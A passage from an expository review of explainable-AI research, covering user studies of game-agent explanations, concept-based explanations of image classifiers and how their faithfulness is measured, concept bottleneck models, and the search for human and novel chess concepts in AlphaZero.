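| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Description and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos helped participants with all four goals, and participants who watched them were still wrong almost half the time. Accuracy with videos ranged from 40.5 per cent for eating dots to 69.3 per cent for eating pills and ghosts. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that wanted to lose a life, where accuracy was 50.5 per cent. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants only had to notice the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with the expected rewards was close to guessing.

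The sentence describing the next action seemed to help people recognise the agent that tried to survive (46.5 per cent). But with these explanations, participants chose "survive" most often whatever the agent's real goal. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe in sensible goals. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants most often thought the agent that tried to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

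Participants were also overconfident. They were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the next-action sentences, and only 28 per cent of those answers were correct. The 48 answers that they were very confident about did even worse, at 21 per cent. Confidence was more informative with the videos, where accuracy rose from 31 per cent for unconfident answers to 60 per cent for very confident ones. (The five "very unconfident" answers, four of them correct, are too few to matter.)

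People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation were no better a guide to their accuracy. The sentences about the next action seemed almost as clear to people as the videos but produced only about half as many correct answers. The expected rewards had the lowest rating for understanding but the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between individual participants' ratings and their accuracy, but each person answered only four questions per explanation, so luck had a large influence on their scores. The comparison between kinds of explanation is more reliable because it rests on 400 answers for each kind.

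Asking people whether an explanation helped them can mislead in both directions. Madumal and colleagues found that people made better predictions but did not clearly feel that they understood more. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people thought they understood even though their answers were not correct. Towers and colleagues also mention two 2023 studies, with different tasks, in which people were confident but did poorly.

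The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and there were no attention checks after the start. The agents also sometimes pursued their own goals badly, which would make those goals harder to recognise.

The best of the four explanations was a video. None of the four used concepts such as "ghost nearby" to explain the agent's behaviour, so the study doesn't show that such explanations would fail. But the video's success does challenge Sreedharan and colleagues' doubts about showing people what happens. A clip of an agent hunting ghosts makes its goal fairly obvious, but a clip of a figure dying beside a skull may leave the viewer unsure which condition was missing. Demonstrations may suit questions about goals, and named conditions may suit questions about failures, but none of these studies compared the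 two on the same questions.

### Concept explanations of image classifiers

Much of the research on image classifiers tests whether people recognise the concepts, which is more basic than whether they understand the system better. Elisha and colleagues highlighted one concept in a picture and asked 58 participants which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. Participants chose correctly 72.1 per cent of the time with ConEx, 58.5 per cent with ACE and 34.3 per cent with a third method, MCD, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

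People matched MCD's concepts less accurately than ACE's, but more of MCD's counted as recognisable (62 against 50 per cent). This difference could be chance (p = 0.35), but it is another reason not to treat these measures as interchangeable. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a similar test in which 72 people picked matching images, spotted the odd one out and named the concept.

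Explanations need recognisable concepts, but someone who recognises a yellow beak may still not know when the classifier will output "hornbill". *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a more direct test of understanding. Participants study pictures with explanations and the classifier's outputs, then predict its outputs. A control group does the same without explanations, because people can often guess the output from the picture alone.

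*Conversational Explanations* (2025) avoids this problem by asking people to choose the best of several classifiers. The researchers selected the pictures so that only someone who understood the explanations could choose correctly. This test suits users who have to decide which system to trust, but it doesn't show whether they could predict that system's next mistake.

So far, there is only modest evidence that concepts help people predict a classifier's output. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, people given concept scores guessed the network's output correctly only slightly more often than people given example images. The task also required a lot of arithmetic and gave participants little chance to learn.

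In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and lay people could change the concepts that a concept bottleneck model had detected and see how its prediction changed. Nearly three-quarters of the lay people's changes to accurate models added or removed a concept. The lay people also became better at recalling the concepts. The experts changed concepts less often over time, which the researchers take as a sign that the experts had learned how the model behaved.

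That interpretation is plausible, but the experts could also have lost interest. They said they gave little weight to the model's predictions and preferred their own judgement. The researchers also point out that users had to find out by trial and error which concepts mattered. Many people outside a study would not make that effort.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of concept. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) notes that user studies have mostly tested concrete categories, such as birds that differ in their beaks or chests. What makes a street scene dangerous is harder to point to than a bird's beak.

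### Whether people notice when the system is wrong

An explanation is most valuable when it helps someone reject a bad decision. People over-rely on an AI system when they accept its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against measuring reliance by how often people agree with the system. If the system is usually right, people can do well by always agreeing with it, without judging its advice.

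A better test asks for the person's answer before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases where the first answer differs from the advice. If the two already agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system. The following invented numbers cover 100 yes-or-no questions on which a person and the system disagree at first:

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
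|---|---|---|
| System right, person adopts its answer | 30 | 45 |
| System right, person keeps the wrong answer (under-reliance) | 30 | 15 |
| System wrong, person adopts its answer (over-reliance) | 10 | 25 |
| System wrong, person keeps the right answer | 30 | 15 |
| Correct final answers | 60 | 60 |

With explanations, the person follows the system 70 times instead of 40 but makes just as many mistakes as before, so the explanations have only made the system more persuasive.

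The evidence is mixed. Students who saw LIME's explanations of the wolf classifier rightly became much less willing to trust it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI system was unreliable. But *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations using rules or examples often made people rely more on a system even when its predictions were wrong.

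The difference probably depends partly on whether the explanation exposed the mistake. Snow is an obviously bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. If the explanation for a wrong decision seems sensible, it gives the user no reason to doubt the decision.

Conversely, an explanation can look wrong when the prediction is right. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), people classified birds with the help of a concept bottleneck model. The researchers analysed whether, when the model's label was correct, people did worse if the model got more concepts wrong. The effect of these errors depended on the type of support people had (χ²(1) = 4.12, p = 0.042). The researchers conclude that wrongly detected concepts can lead users to reject correct predictions, and that letting users correct the concepts may reduce this.

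The result is only just significant and comes from one dataset, so it needs to be replicated. But the behaviour makes sense, because someone who reads that a bird has a red wing, and can see that the wing is brown, has good reason to doubt the label. Users can't easily tell that the mistake didn't affect the answer. Grounding errors can therefore reduce users' trust in a system even when its decisions are sound.

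Showing people reasons against a system's decision might keep them from relying on it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which such counter-explanations reduced over-reliance compared with explanations that only supported the system's answer. It proposes showing counter-explanations when a user's trust is high, on the theory that they make people stop and think. Showing them constantly could make people reject good advice.

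The foil method may lead users to over-rely on the agent, because it only explains what is wrong with the user's alternative. If the agent's model is wrong, the user gets a clear reason to abandon a plan that may have been better. Sreedharan and colleagues tested only correct explanations, so their studies can't show how people would react to a wrong one. Reward decomposition is more balanced because it can also show the disadvantages of the agent's own choice.

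## Whether the explanation matches the network

The explanation "zebra, because of the stripes" can be wrong about the network in several ways. The network may encode the stripes without using them, or it may use something that usually occurs with them. The detector for "striped" may also respond to something other than stripes.

These errors are hard to find in photographs because nobody knows for certain what the network uses. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Elements, a generated dataset of pictures of simple shapes with different colours and textures. The researchers chose which concepts define each class, so they knew what an accurate network had to recognise. They used the dataset to test concept activation vectors and TCAV scores. A TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the vector raises the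 class score.

### When the name of a concept misleads

In one test by Nicolson and colleagues, a class consisted of pictures with a striped triangle on the left. The vector for "striped" had a high TCAV score. They also trained separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. The score for stripes on the left was high, but the score for stripes on the right often did not differ significantly from the scores of random vectors. So the network encoded stripes on the right, but there was no evidence that it used them for this class. A user who learned only that stripes matter would wrongly expect stripes on the right to count too.

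If the example pictures for the concept "striped" contain stripes only at the edges, the concept's vector may stand for stripes at the edges rather than stripes in general. An analyst can check for this in a convolutional network, which keeps a grid of activations for positions in the picture. The vector has a separate part for each position, and the length of that part shows how much the position counts.

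A concept can also get a high TCAV score because it is correlated with another concept that the network uses. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The network had to recognise striped triangles of any colour, but "red" scored highly along with "striped" and "triangle". When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, "red" no longer scored highly. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in a test set of 5,000 pictures, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely that it used redness. They are probably right, but the network could have raised its output slightly for red shapes and still classified every triangle correctly.

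Researchers tested concept detectors on a network that diagnoses melanoma and found that some failed to recognise their concepts. When they trained vectors for clinical signs against random pictures, the classifiers were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign as negative examples raised the accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent. Vectors for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80 to 90 per cent. An analyst who computes TCAV scores without checking these accuracies could attach a dermatologist's term to a direction that has little to do with it.

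Even a vector that detects its concept well can give contradictory results in different layers. In Elements, every layer encoded the shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy, but the concept "cross" influenced the class "solid red squares" positively in one layer and negatively in the next. In a network trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

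To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. However, 23 per cent of the Elements results and 14 per cent of the ImageNet results were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

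Results can differ between layers because a step along the vector in one layer usually doesn't become a step along the corresponding vector in the next. Nicolson and colleagues prove that it would do so only if the computation between the layers were linear, except for a component that repeats exactly once per step. They consider this unlikely in a real network and suspect that the layers represent different aspects of a concept. They still think the vectors are useful, but recommend testing several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts.

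### Removing concepts and watching the output

A deletion test measures faithfulness by removing concepts in the explanation's order of importance, starting with the most important, and rerunning the network after each removal. If the class score falls quickly, the ranking is supposed to be faithful. Methods differ in how they remove a concept. ACE covers the relevant pixels in grey, MCD fills them in with a plausible background, and CRAFT sets the amount of the concept to zero and reconstructs the activations.

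In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) reject these deletion tests. They argue that it is unclear how to remove one concept completely without affecting others. A grey patch over a bus's wheel, for example, also hides part of the bus. The altered picture or activations may also be unlike anything the network encountered in training, so the network's score could fall because the input is strange. They cite research in which a model's behaviour on such unrealistic inputs hid its dependence on undesirable features of ordinary inputs. An auditor who relied on deletion tests could miss this kind of dependence in a company's model.

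Researchers still have reason to remove concepts, because users often want to know what the network would have done without the stripes, and a deletion test is at least an attempt to answer that question. A generator that removes the stripes realistically would reduce the problem, although Rahman and colleagues found with skin lesions that other concepts easily change as well.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

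Kumar and Ahuja prefer to test whether the explanation contains enough information to reproduce the network's output. They use a surrogate s that receives only the explanation E(x) of an input x, and compare its output with the network's output φ(x):

faithfulness error = average over inputs of d(φ(x), s(E(x)))

Here d measures how far apart the two outputs are. The surrogate should be simple because it stands for the calculation a user would have to do to get from the explanation to the output. It should also use everything in the explanation, and the comparison should cover all classes.

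They find that two earlier measures meet none of these requirements. The one introduced with the method ICE reconstructs the activations from the concepts and passes them through the rest of the original network. The one introduced with ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network with about a million parameters to do the reconstruction. Neither measure uses the importance that the explanation assigns to each concept, so an explanation would get the same score whether its importances were correct or invented.

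Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses a weighted sum and needs no training:

score for class i = Σₖ (importance of concept k for class i) × (amount of concept k)

It then calculates two errors. One is the average difference between the network's and the surrogate's raw class scores. The other compares the probabilities p and p̂ that they assign to the classes:

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

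If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is 0.2. An error of 0 means the probabilities are identical, and an error of 1 means the network and the surrogate put all their probability on different classes.

To compare the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They explained a network trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about 100 kinds of object. The perfect explanation consisted of the weights of the network's own final layer. They then made the importances random, and finally the concepts as well. The error should be zero at first and then increase:

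| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.865 | 0.000 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.125 | 0.882 | 0.883 |

The figures are probability errors, and the ConceptSHAP column shows one of two versions tested. This version rated the completely random explanation as the most faithful, presumably because its small network learned to compensate for the random concepts. ICE's measure didn't detect the random importances. Only SURF passed, but its surrogate has the same form as the network's final layer, so it was bound to reproduce the perfect explanation exactly. The check gives good reason to distrust the other two measures, but it is weaker evidence that SURF measures everything that matters.

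With random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the same class as the network for 97.5 per cent of the pictures, but its probability error was 0.862. A surrogate can therefore agree with the network on the most likely class while making large errors in the probabilities.

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that find concepts without labels. Each could use five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
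|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One dictionary for all classes | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | Like MCD, with automatically segmented objects | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | Groups of directions for each class | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | Factorised activations | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | Repeatedly factorised activations | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions that preserve the network's accuracy | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
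| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition of the activations | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

The last column shows how well the surrogate's ranking of all classes matches the network's, where 1 is a perfect match. CRAFT and ConceptSHAP had about the same probability error as the completely random explanation, and CDISCO had a higher one.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. This seems too harsh on the best methods if the user only wants to know why the network chose its top class, since four methods nearly always reproduced that choice. But the low rank correlations are a problem for contrastive explanations. A user who asks why the network chose "hornbill" and not "toucan" needs accurate scores for both birds.

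The order was different for a network that predicts attributes of faces, where MCD's surrogate was correct for 96.6 per cent of the attributes and the sparse autoencoder's for 81.9 per cent. For a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

Kumar and Ahuja blame many of the errors on learning concepts separately for each class. To calculate the score for "bus" in a picture of a cat, the surrogate has to apply concepts learned only from pictures of buses. MCD, HU-MCD and ICE also add a remainder to account for what their concepts miss. This remainder is uninterpretable, and the user never sees it.

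Using more concepts doesn't reliably make explanations more faithful. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the errors. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily at first and then levelled off, which suggests that they have a natural number of concepts. Faithfulness doesn't make concepts easy to understand. MCD came third here, yet in Elisha and colleagues' study, participants recognised its concepts less often than those of the other two methods.

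SURF also covers only the network's final layer, where the output is a weighted sum. It can't show whether an explanation describes the earlier layers correctly, and it doesn't test whether the concepts have the right names.

### Accurate classifiers with meaningless concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts its answer from concepts alone, so its weights describe its own decisions exactly. But the explanation is still wrong if the number called "striped" doesn't measure stripes. In their 2026 study of bottlenecks added to trained networks, Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore call the step from activations to concepts faithful if it predicts the true concepts as accurately as possible on the pictures the classifier will be used for, which differs from Kumar and Ahuja's definition. A bottleneck could be faithful in Schmalwasser and colleagues' sense and still decide differently from the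 original network.

They also explain why, as they found on CIFAR-100, random concepts can support almost as accurate a classifier as meaningful ones. Suppose that a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and that someone invents two "concepts" with arbitrary weights:

"striped" = 2a₁ + a₂
"furry" = a₁ − a₂

Neither has anything to do with its name, but together they contain all the information in the layer:

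a₁ = ("striped" + "furry") / 3
a₂ = ("striped" − 2 × "furry") / 3

The final classifier can learn weights that undo the mixing, and it will then be as accurate as the original network. Real layers have many more activations, but these often vary in far fewer independent ways than the number of units. If they vary in only m ways, m random concepts can be enough to recover the activations exactly under certain assumptions.

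To test the concepts directly, Schmalwasser and colleagues used pictures from Elements that each contained a single object. They compared the classifier that the bottleneck had learned with an oracle classifier, which applies the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. For example, the rule gives "red striped square" if the concepts "red", "striped" and "square" are present. The oracle can't compensate for wrong concepts, so its accuracy drops if they don't mean what they should:

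| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of pictures | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The last three rows use labels from models that match pictures with words. The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case, even when the concepts were so poor that the oracle did little better than guessing (about 3 per cent). Grounding DINO got 85 per cent of the concepts right, but this is not necessarily a good result. It struggled to detect the concepts that were present, and probably got many right by detecting nothing, since most concepts are absent from a picture of one object.

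Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two reasons for such failures. When the concept examples come from different pictures, the same concept can produce different activations. A developer can estimate this risk by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart from their activations. If it makes errors at a rate of ε, the estimated difference is

2(1 − 2ε)

which is 0 if it does no better than guessing and 2 if it is always right. In the experiments, this estimate had a correlation of more than 0.9 with how much worse the concepts became on the new pictures. It also requires no concept labels for the task, so a developer could use it before trusting an explanation.

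The other reason is systematic mistakes in the labels. If a model mislabels a random quarter of the pictures, the mistakes largely cancel out in training, but if it labels a boat wherever there is water, the bottleneck learns to treat water as a boat. Schmalwasser and colleagues measure systematic error by the correlation between the labelling errors and the network's activations. Grounding DINO did slightly better on this measure than CLIP and DINOv3 (0.142 against 0.152 and 0.155), yet the oracle did far worse with Grounding DINO's concepts. The correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to which model a developer should use.

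These results are from artificial shapes on a white background. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, so its labels may be much better for the photographs that people usually want to explain. But the problem would remain, because a learned classifier can compensate for bad concepts in photographs too.

### Whether the agent acts on its own model

Explanations of plans in terms of missing preconditions or high costs describe the agent's model of the task, not the computation that chose the action. Sreedharan and colleagues connect the two by assuming that the agent decides soundly on the basis of this model. They acknowledge that any post hoc explanation may fail to reflect how a system decides. But the confidence they calculate is the probability that a concept belongs in a correct description of the model, so it could be 0.99 for the skull even if the agent would still have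 jumped if the skull had not been there.

The assumption is reasonable for a planning program that searches the model for a plan that works. It is less safe for a network that learned its policy from rewards, because the model may be a simulator that the policy never uses. Even a sound planner may not have rejected the user's alternative for the stated reason. If it stops at the first plan that works, it may have found the jump without evaluating walking left.

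A developer could test the explanation by removing only the skull in a simulator and running the agent again. If the agent still jumped, the skull probably wasn't the reason. Sreedharan and colleagues didn't run this test. In Sokoban, they produced both the plan and the alternative by playing the game themselves, so there was no agent's decision for the explanation to match.

Without the assumption, the explanation gives a reason one plan is better than another in the task, but not the reason the agent chose it. The AI researcher Pat Langley calls this a preference account. It is enough for a player who wants to know whether walking left would work, or for a manager deciding whether to approve a proposed delivery route, because both can compare the plans without knowing how the system found its own. The model of the task still has to be right, but an explanation may help users notice if it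 isn't, for example because they know that the skull is harmless.

An explanation of why an action was a good choice is not enough to predict what the agent will do when the situation changes. Suppose a game-playing agent jumps out of habit on a screen where "there is a skull on the left" is a good reason to jump. The same habit may lead it into danger on another screen. After an accident, an explanation that gives a good reason for a robot's action might even distract engineers from the fault if the robot acted for a different reason.

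### Using an interpretable model instead

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation matched a network perfectly, nobody would need the network. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the network 90 per cent of the time, a user can't tell whether a particular decision is among the other 10 per cent.

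Rudin also argues that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate, especially when the data consists of meaningful facts such as a person's age and criminal record. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts have used.

Her first argument is strong for surrogates meant to describe a whole network, but weaker for answers to narrow questions. "Walking left fails on this screen because of the skull" can be completely correct even though it leaves out almost everything about the agent's model. Her second argument doesn't apply easily to photographs, where a single pixel means nothing. Kumar and Ahuja state that models with built-in explanations often perform worse than black boxes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results support this, since their concepts-only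 classifiers lost accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply to Rudin that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. The random bottlenecks show why, since anyone can read their weights but the concepts mean nothing. Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking only that explanations use the user's vocabulary, however the system makes its decisions. This seems right for questions about alternative plans, because an agent with a readable policy would still have to work out why the user's plan fails.

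Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT to keep the accuracy of a large image network while making it possible to trace its answers back to concepts. They replace the usual layers with B-cos layers, which have no constant terms. With an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|ᴮ⁻¹

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two. If B = 2, x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then w · x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. For this input, the unit behaves exactly as if it had the fixed weights (0.6, 0). The same is true of a whole stack of such layers, so one can write the class score as an exact sum over the concepts in FaCT's sparse autoencoder:

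class score = Σₖ contribution of concept k

In one photograph, the concept for yellow contributes 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". One can trace each concept back to the pixels in the same way.

This removes the gap between an explanation and the model it describes, but users could still misread the contributions. In the example unit, the second part of the input contributes nothing to the output. But if that part changed from 4 to 0, the input would point in the same direction as w, the cosine would be 1, and the output would rise from 1.8 to 3. Similarly, a contribution of 4.3 per cent doesn't mean the score would be 4.3 per cent lower without the yellow.

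Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore ran deletion tests. When they removed concepts in order of contribution, the class score and the accuracy fell faster than with other ways of ranking the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja's objections apply to this test too, but the results suggest that contributions are a better guide to a concept's importance than the other rankings. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after they removed only a few concepts, which contributed to every decision. The network relies heavily on such concepts, but they may do little to explain why it chose one class over another.

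FaCT's loss of less than 3 per cent in accuracy is encouraging for Rudin's position, but that is relative to the B-cos network it was built from, so it leaves out any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers. FaCT also doesn't help someone who has to explain an ordinary network that is already in use. An organisation that can choose its model should consider one like FaCT for important decisions, but it would still need to check whether the concepts' names are right.

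### From the model to the world

Scientists sometimes explain a network to learn about the phenomenon it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model doesn't justify conclusions about how the world works. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Both can be true even if the model reaches its predictions by a different process from the one that produces the outcomes in nature.

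A faithful explanation can identify what a network used to make a prediction without showing that it is part of the disease. Suppose doctors place a ruler next to skin lesions that worry them, and a network learns to predict melanoma from the rulers in the photographs. The network could be reliable for as long as doctors keep doing this, and "the ruler raised the score" would be a faithful explanation. Nobody would conclude that rulers cause cancer, but if the network used an unfamiliar pattern in the skin instead, a researcher might well take it for part of the disease, although the explanation would provide no better evidence for that.

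A more detailed explanation wouldn't help, because it would only reveal more about the network. Oh and Jin apply this argument to mechanistic interpretability too. Someone who knew every step of the network's computation would still need other evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment, that the disease works in a similar way.

A model seems to tell us more about causes if it also correctly predicts what happens when people intervene, for example by treating the lesion. But somebody has to carry out the interventions to check those predictions, and Oh and Jin count such experiments as outside evidence.

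They acknowledge that explanations can suggest how a phenomenon might work. Even then, a scientist needs background knowledge or a possible test to separate promising suggestions from accidents of the training data. A dermatologist can dismiss the ruler immediately because she knows why it is in the picture. If a pattern were unfamiliar, she would have to look for it in patients whose photographs weren't used in training, and then investigate what causes it.

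## When people have no concept for what the network uses

If a network diagnosed melanoma from a pattern in the skin that dermatologists had never noticed, they would have no term for it. An explanation limited to their existing terms might leave the pattern out. It might instead substitute the closest term, which is worse because the dermatologist would have no sign that anything was missing.

The search for preconditions by Sreedharan and colleagues detects that the vocabulary is insufficient when no candidates remain. However, a concept that usually accompanies the true condition can remain a candidate, and the search then misses the problem.

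### How a related concept survives the search

Suppose that a passage in a game is safe half of the time and deadly the other half, depending on a counter in the game's memory that players never see. A torch on the wall usually burns while the passage is safe. In 1,000 game states, the two coincide as follows:

| | Passage safe | Passage deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Torch lit | 490 | 10 |
| Torch out | 10 | 490 |

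A player asks why the agent didn't walk through the passage when it was deadly and the torch was out. The player's vocabulary includes "the torch is lit" but nothing about the counter. The simple search discards a concept as soon as it finds a state where walking works without it. Since the torch is lit in 98 per cent of the states where walking works, the probability that "the torch is lit" remains after 30 successful samples is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. The system would then report that walking failed because the torch was out.

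Its confidence would also be extremely high. The formula uses the torch's frequency in all states, 50 per cent, as the chance of seeing it lit if it were irrelevant. Thirty successful samples with a lit torch raise the confidence to 1 / (1 + 0.5³⁰), about one part in a billion below 1, so no practical confidence threshold would catch this mistake.

More samples would help the simple search, because the torch has less than a 2 per cent chance of still being a candidate after 200 successes. They would not help the version that allows for classifier errors, which Sreedharan and colleagues used in their experiments. If the torch classifier is right 99 per cent of the time, each "lit" result multiplies the odds by 1.98 and each "unlit" result by 0.02. On average, 100 successes would produce about 97 "lit" results and three "unlit" ones. The confidence would again be almost exactly 1, because the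 search would treat the three exceptions as classifier errors.

The player would also have trouble noticing the mistake, because waiting for the torch before walking works 98 per cent of the time. But a player who lights the torch during the deadly half and then walks will die, because the torch has no effect on the passage.

A developer could find the error by putting out the torch in a safe state and changing nothing else. If walking still works, the torch isn't a precondition.

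Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar danger for systems that interpret people's demonstrations. Such a system might settle on a hypothesis that uses familiar concepts when it needs a new concept, so they suggest that it always stay somewhat uncertain. That is good advice, but in the torch example the evidence supports the wrong concept.

### Asking the user for more concepts

When a system asks the user for more concepts, a saliency map can help only if the missing concept is visible on the screen. If the floor of the passage flickered faintly before it became deadly, a map might highlight the floor, and the player might then add "the floor is flickering". With the invisible counter, there would be nothing on the screen to highlight.

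If the system tests many suggested concepts on the same samples, an irrelevant one is likely to survive by chance. Suppose a user suggests 20 irrelevant concepts, each present in 90 per cent of states. Each has only a 4 per cent chance of surviving 30 successful samples, but the chance that at least one survives is about 58 per cent. The system should therefore test any survivor again on new samples, and then change it in the simulator if possible.

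This method works for concepts that the user knows but didn't think to mention. If the user lacks the concept, the system has to teach it, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest borrowing from tutoring software. Research on this has mostly used chess, where programs have long been stronger than the best players.

### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations.

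In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero's neural network encodes concepts that chess players use. They wrote 116 concepts as small programs, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They added the components that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate a position, including king safety and piece mobility.

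For each concept, they trained a linear model to predict its value from the activations of one layer, usually on 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. For comparison, they predicted the same values from the raw input and from an untrained network.

Many concepts became predictable, often after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network also came to value the pieces roughly as people do. The weights that best predicted the network's expected result from counts of each side's pieces were close to the values in chess manuals.

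However, McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions show only a correlation, and don't establish that the network uses the concepts. Accuracy typically stopped rising after about the tenth of 20 layers, which suggests the later layers compute things that weren't on the list. When the researchers split the activations into recurring patterns without any labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

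Even a human concept that seemed to fit could differ systematically from what the network encoded. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 positions where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured. They suspect that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead in an exchange of pieces, while Stockfish does this in its search. A user told only that the network encodes "the score" would miss this difference.

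### Teaching new chess concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers looked for ideas behind whole sequences of moves because a chess plan usually takes several moves.

They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, because the stronger version might have learned something there that the weaker one hadn't. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones that its search had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations after t moves of the chosen and the worse continuation, they looked for the vector v that minimises

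|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

subject to

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so the concept involves few units. The search has to exclude the zero vector because it would satisfy the condition trivially.

Suppose a layer has two units and the continuations last two moves. After the first and second moves, the activations are (3, 1) and (4, 2) in the chosen continuation, and (1, 1) and (2, 3) in the worse one. The dot product of the vector (1, 0) with the activations is 3 in the chosen continuation and 1 in the worse one after the first move, then 4 and 2 after the second, so the vector separates the continuations without using the second unit. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the chosen continuation should have the lower value instead.

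This produces many vectors, some of which describe familiar ideas or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They collected other positions in which the concept's vector separated AlphaZero's choice from a worse continuation. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

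A second filter tested novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in the network's activations on human games, and then from those on AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = (error with human games) − (error with AlphaZero's games)

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive regardless of how many patterns they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Together, the filters left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but not that no player has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective.

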